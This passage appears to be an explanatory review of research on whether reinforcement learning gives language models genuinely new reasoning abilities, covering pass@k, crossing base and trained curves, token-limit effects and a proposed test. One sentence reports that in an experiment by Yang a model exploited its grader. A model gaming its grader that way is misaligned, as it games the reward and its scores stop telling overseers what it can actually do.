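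New problems help most when the model gets nearly every training problem right. AlphaMath had reached that point, and Chen and colleagues suggest collecting more questions and answers from the internet. The new problems should be ones the model sometimes solves.

The loop should stop when two rounds in a row bring no gain beyond the noise on held-out problems, and neither a restart nor new problems have helped. A rising share of flawed solutions is a reason to stop sooner, unless a better check is available. The final model should come from the best round, which may not be the last, and its final score should be measured on problems that were not used to choose it.

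## Judging whether the model can do anything new

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a trained model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because accuracy also rises when the model becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

Suppose the base model solves a problem on 2% of its tries. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. Training that raises the success rate to 60% makes the model 30 times as reliable on this problem, which is very useful, but the base model could already find the solution. To show a new ability, the trained model has to solve problems that the base model fails even with a great many tries.

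Researchers look for such problems by measuring pass@k at large k, using the Codex paper's estimator, which uses n samples per problem. If 5 of 256 samples are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@64 is 77% and pass@256 is 100%. When k equals n, the estimate for a single problem is always 0% or 100%, so one lucky sample is enough to count the problem as solved. Drawing more samples than the largest k of interest makes the estimate steadier.

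Pass@256 must be calculated for each problem and then averaged, because it can't be worked out from average accuracy. A model with an average accuracy of 2% would have a pass@256 near 100% if it solved every problem on 2% of its tries, but only 2% if it solved 2% of the problems every time and the rest never.

### Curves that cross

The best-known test of this kind had a discouraging result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Other tests covered programming and questions about images. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 tries per problem.

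The trained models were ahead with one or a few tries, but the base models caught up and then usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 fell behind as the number of tries grew.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

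| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps. After that, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points, but accuracy on the test problems rose by only 3, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4.

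The curves don't cross everywhere, though. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries on MATH-500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). One of the six also stayed about half a percentage point ahead on the competition problems. These differences are small, and the models solve nearly all of MATH-500 in that many tries, but the paper's claim that base models do better on every benchmark is too strong.

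Comparing the individual problems each model solved gives a similar result. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved all of those and four more. In one part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems and its starting model solved 23. The trained model solved only one problem that the starting model did not.

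Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the base model assigns to the solution's tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like the ones the base model was most likely to write. However, they tested only two problems, and perplexity averages over every token, so a decisive step with a one-in-a-million probability would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%. The measurement shows that the two models write similarly, but it could easily miss one new idea.

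Distillation was the exception. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, while RLVR as practised in 2025 makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already sample.

### Guesses, short training and tiny chances

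Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Someone guessing AIME answers at random would answer 23% of the problems correctly within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. A base model spreads its answers more widely than a trained one, so lucky guesses should raise its score more.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution to five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one to four of six. The two models' curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck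 is nearly impossible.

When Wen and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME up to 1,024 tries. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, but the AIME check is too small to settle how much guessing matters.

Another objection is that the training was too short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But pass@256 fell as that run went on, so more steps alone are unlikely to help. Sampling 32 solutions to each problem instead of 8 raised pass@k a little at large k. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model.

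The most basic objection is about what "can" means. A model that succeeds once in a million tries can't solve the problem in any practical sense. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so asking whether a model can solve a problem only makes sense with a limit on the number of tries. They consider 128 or 1,024 tries realistic.

Problems that a model almost never solves are also of little use for training it. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, estimate that a model with a 0.1% success rate on a hard problem may need 10,000 or more sampled solutions for a stable update. To avoid this, they first fine-tune the model on several solutions to each hard problem. Some come from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, so the method relies on outside annotations.

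A user also has to recognise the right answer. If 2% of the solutions are correct, a majority vote will probably choose a wrong answer, and the user needs an answer key or another good check to find the right one. If 60% are correct, the vote will almost always be right. Going from 2% to 60% may therefore make an unusable model usable, even if it adds nothing to the set of problems the model can solve in 256 tries.

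### What a gain is made of

Part of a gain in score may come only from better formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less.

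They then looked inside the model for the features that training had strengthened. Most had to do with layout, such as step breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions. Adding these features to the base model's internal activity, without any training, brought its strict score to 19.2%. Longer training did more than this, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8% over another 2,000 steps.

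Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Solving them after training therefore doesn't show a new ability, but grade-school problems are a poor test of that.

A more detailed breakdown comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which compares 20 released models with the models their developers started from. Every accuracy score depends on a token limit, because a solution that runs out of tokens has no final answer. Let $f$ be the share of solutions that finish within the limit and $a$ the share of finished solutions that are correct. Accuracy is then $fa$, and if training changes the two shares to $f'$ and $a'$, the gain is

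$$f'a' - fa = (f'-f)\,a' + f\,(a'-a)$$

A model's accuracy can rise because it finishes more of its solutions or because it gets more of the finished ones right. For example, a model that finishes 50% of its solutions and gets 60% of those right has an accuracy of 30%. If training raises these shares to 90% and 70%, accuracy rises to 63%. Getting 70% of finished solutions right, with no change in how many it finishes, would raise accuracy by only 5 points, to 35%. The other 28 points come from finishing more solutions.

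Yang separates out a third part, called reach, for problems that only one of the two models can solve. Each model writes eight solutions per problem. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight and gets every one wrong. With $U$ for the problems the starting model leaves unsolved, $U'$ for those the trained model leaves unsolved, and $n$ for the total number of problems,

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{q \in U} \text{acc}_{\text{trained}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} \text{acc}_{\text{start}}(q)\right)$$

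where acc is a model's accuracy on problem $q$. Yang adjusts the other two terms so that all three add up exactly to the gain.

The subtraction corrects for chance, which matters because each model gets only eight tries. Suppose both models have a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try. The starting model will fail all eight tries 43% of the time, and the trained model will succeed at least once 57% of the time. On about a quarter of such problems, the trained model will therefore seem to have solved something new even though it is no better than the starting model. The reverse happens equally often, so the subtraction cancels out these chance differences on average.

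### Finishing, reliability and very little reach

The 20 models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all were trained on mathematics. Yang tested them on 300 physics problems, 671 physics problems from harder or less selected sources, MATH-500, and 276 recent competition problems. The physics problems test whether the gains carry over to a subject that made up little or none of most models' training.

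With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. Much of the gap between the trained and starting models closed when the starting models had a higher limit. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

Yang therefore also compared each pair at the limit used during the trained model's training. The table shows five of the 20 pairs on the 300 physics problems. The changes are in percentage points, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

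| Trained model | Token limit | Solutions finished | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

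ProRL v2 has by far the largest gain, and all of it comes from finishing more solutions on time. Its measured change in reliability is negative, partly because the problems it newly finishes are harder than the rest. On problems that both models finish, its reliability rose by 2.3 points. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its solutions, and reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points.

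Reach averaged 0.3 points over the 20 pairs and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Some of this came from the grading. When Yang used a more lenient grader, the reach of Skywork-OR1-32B fell from 1.3 to 0.4 points.

Yang then checked 144 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its starting model got wrong eight times out of eight. Of the 121 cases in the main batch,

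- the starting model solved 87 when it got 56 more tries
- 22 disappeared when both models wrote new solutions
- 9 were differences in the form of the answer, like that between 0.000225 g and 0.225 mg
- 3 held up

Yang read the other 23 without drawing more samples, and 2 of them held up. That makes 5 of 144, or 3.5%.

Gains in reliability also seem to come from knowledge the model already had. Yang sampled 40 physics problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model then read the solutions to find the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in grading, and on 2 the proposed step did not matter. On the other 26, the starting model had also written the decisive step in its own solutions, but often failed to carry it through.

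The physics result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning rarely enabled these models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, but it doesn't directly show what a base model could learn by itself. All of the starting models had already learned to reason at length from other models, and most had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. According to Yue and colleagues, that kind of training widens the range of problems a model can solve, so Yang measured what reinforcement learning adds after a model has learned from a teacher.

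Yang also defines reach strictly. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight solutions unfinished, Yang counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability, not reach. Such problems supplied about a tenth of the gain for models trained with ample token limits and about a third for those trained with tight ones. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach from about zero to 6.7 points, though some of that would still come from the token limit. For the models trained with tight limits, the starting models solved 37 of 84 such cases when they had 64,000 tokens.

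Finally, a related model could already solve 300 of the physics problems at least sometimes, which limits how high reach could be on them. Yang added the harder problems for this reason, and reach stayed below 2 points on those too.

In a separate experiment, Yang tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to set up physics problems, which was its weakness. Setting up a problem means choosing the right principle and deciding which effects matter. Yang supplied the setup in five ways, including hints in the prompt and complete solutions from a teacher. Yang couldn't evaluate one method because the model exploited the grader, and none of the other four did better on new problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but didn't help on other problems. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so larger runs might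 turn out differently.

### The case for new abilities

NVIDIA researchers made the main opposing claim in 2025, when they introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They report that training a model for long enough, on varied enough tasks, expands the set of problems it can solve.

*Scaling Up RL* describes how such a run avoids settling on a few kinds of solution. NVIDIA's researchers sampled at a high temperature, 1.2, though they found that this only delays the loss of variety. They also let each update raise a token's probability to as much as 1.4 times its old value, where GRPO usually allows 1.2. The training tasks included 96 kinds of logic puzzle, which improved the most, by 54.8% on average, compared with 14.7% for mathematics. New abilities are likely to appear on puzzles because the starting model had probably practised them less. But those figures measure success on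 a single try, which can improve without any new ability.

Yang's results give ProRL some support. ProRL v2 trained for a total of 3,000 steps on data that included science. It solved three of the 34 physics and mathematics problems that its starting model got wrong eight times out of eight, counting a problem as solved if at least half of the tries were correct. By the same measure, the starting model solved none of the 167 problems that ProRL v2 got wrong eight times out of eight. Two of the five physics cases that held up also came from ProRL v2. However, the number of training steps did not predict reach across the models Yang studied, and ProRL falls outside the annotation-free setting because its starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

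The largest reported gain at many tries comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They start from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled solution is wrong, which is the usual outcome on the problems where a new ability would show. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 solutions to each training problem, and sort the problems by how many tries the model needs.
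2. Have a teacher model write solutions to a few problems near the limit. Some are ones that the model solves only after more than 32 tries, and the others are ones that it doesn't solve in 256. Fine-tune the model on these solutions.
3. Run GRPO on problems from a suitable range of difficulty.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of the curriculum on each of five models, using only 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 26.7% to 45.6% with the curriculum and stayed at 26.7% with ordinary RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on two of the three tests.

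Some of this may not be new reasoning. One of the five starting models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one try, although a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024 in experiments by Kim and colleagues. The larger model's low scores suggest that many of its solutions ran out of tokens or gave answers in a form the grader didn't recognise. If so, part of the rise in pass@256 could come from learning to finish solutions or format answers correctly. Cai and colleagues also did not report the models' scores after training on the teacher's solutions alone, so it isn't clear how much the reinforcement learning added.

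The method falls outside the annotation-free setting because it uses a teacher, even though the teacher supplies very little text. Yang found the same pattern on the harder physics problems, where the two models with the most reach were QuestA (1.8 points) and KnowRL (1.5 points). QuestA's training prompts contained part of a reference solution, and most of KnowRL's contained hints about the knowledge needed.

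### Tasks that the base model always fails

A cleaner test uses a task designed so that the base model fails even with many attempts. Suppose the task is to apply an invented rule 40 times in a row, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. Its chance of getting all 40 right is $0.7^{40}$, or about one in 1.6 million, so even 10,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail.

Reinforcement learning on this task alone would fail too, because no solution would earn a reward. But the model solves a five-step version on 17% of its tries, which is enough to learn from. If practice on short versions raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will solve the 40-step version 67% of the time.

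This complicates the distinction between making a model more reliable and extending what it can solve. The base model could already do every step, and training only made the steps more reliable. Yet the complete solution was out of reach before training and routine afterwards. Training added no new ability if only new steps count, as in Yang's check for decisive steps, but it added a large one if newly solved problems count, as in pass@k.

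Two earlier experiments worked in roughly this way, and neither used a teacher's solutions. In STaR, GPT-J without hints learned to add longer numbers only after it had mastered shorter ones. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the model practised on easier theorems and then proved nearly 10% of the targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unproved after 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 per target. Lean's proof checking rules out lucky guesses. This result is the best evidence here that a loop can by itself extend what a model can do. However, the experiment compared the model with another training method rather than with the base model given the same number of attempts, and the prover had already been trained extensively in Lean.

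### A test for new ability

A fair test has to rule out the simpler explanations one at a time.

1. **Give both models the same token budget.** It should be at least as large as the limit used in training. Report how many solutions each model finishes, along with strict and lenient scores. If the base model still leaves many solutions unfinished, raise the limit for both.
2. **Let the base model do its best.** Try several prompts and temperatures for each model on separate problems. Yue and colleagues found that base models get worse at temperatures above 1, while trained models hardly change, so a high temperature would favour the trained one.
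3. **Use fresh problems.** They should be newer than both models or newly generated, because either model may have memorised an older benchmark. Answers should be hard to guess.
4. **Draw many samples.** For pass@256, 512 or more per problem from each model is a sensible number. Plot the whole curve, and list the problems that only one of the models solves, in both directions.
5. **Sample those problems again.** A first batch will always contain some lucky wins and unlucky failures. Choose the problems from one batch and measure the success rates on another.
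6. **Read the solutions.** Check that the trained model's reasoning is sound and that the base model's answers are wrong in substance, not just in form. Then look for the decisive step in the base model's failed solutions.

However many times the base model fails on a problem, this can't prove that its success rate is zero. If it fails on all of $n$ independent tries, its success rate is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. Cai and colleagues calculate that this bound is about 1.2% for 256 tries. It falls to 0.3% for 1,024 tries and 0.03% for 10,000. A careful report would therefore give the success rates before and after training, for example "below 0.3% before training and 60% after", and the number of tries behind each.
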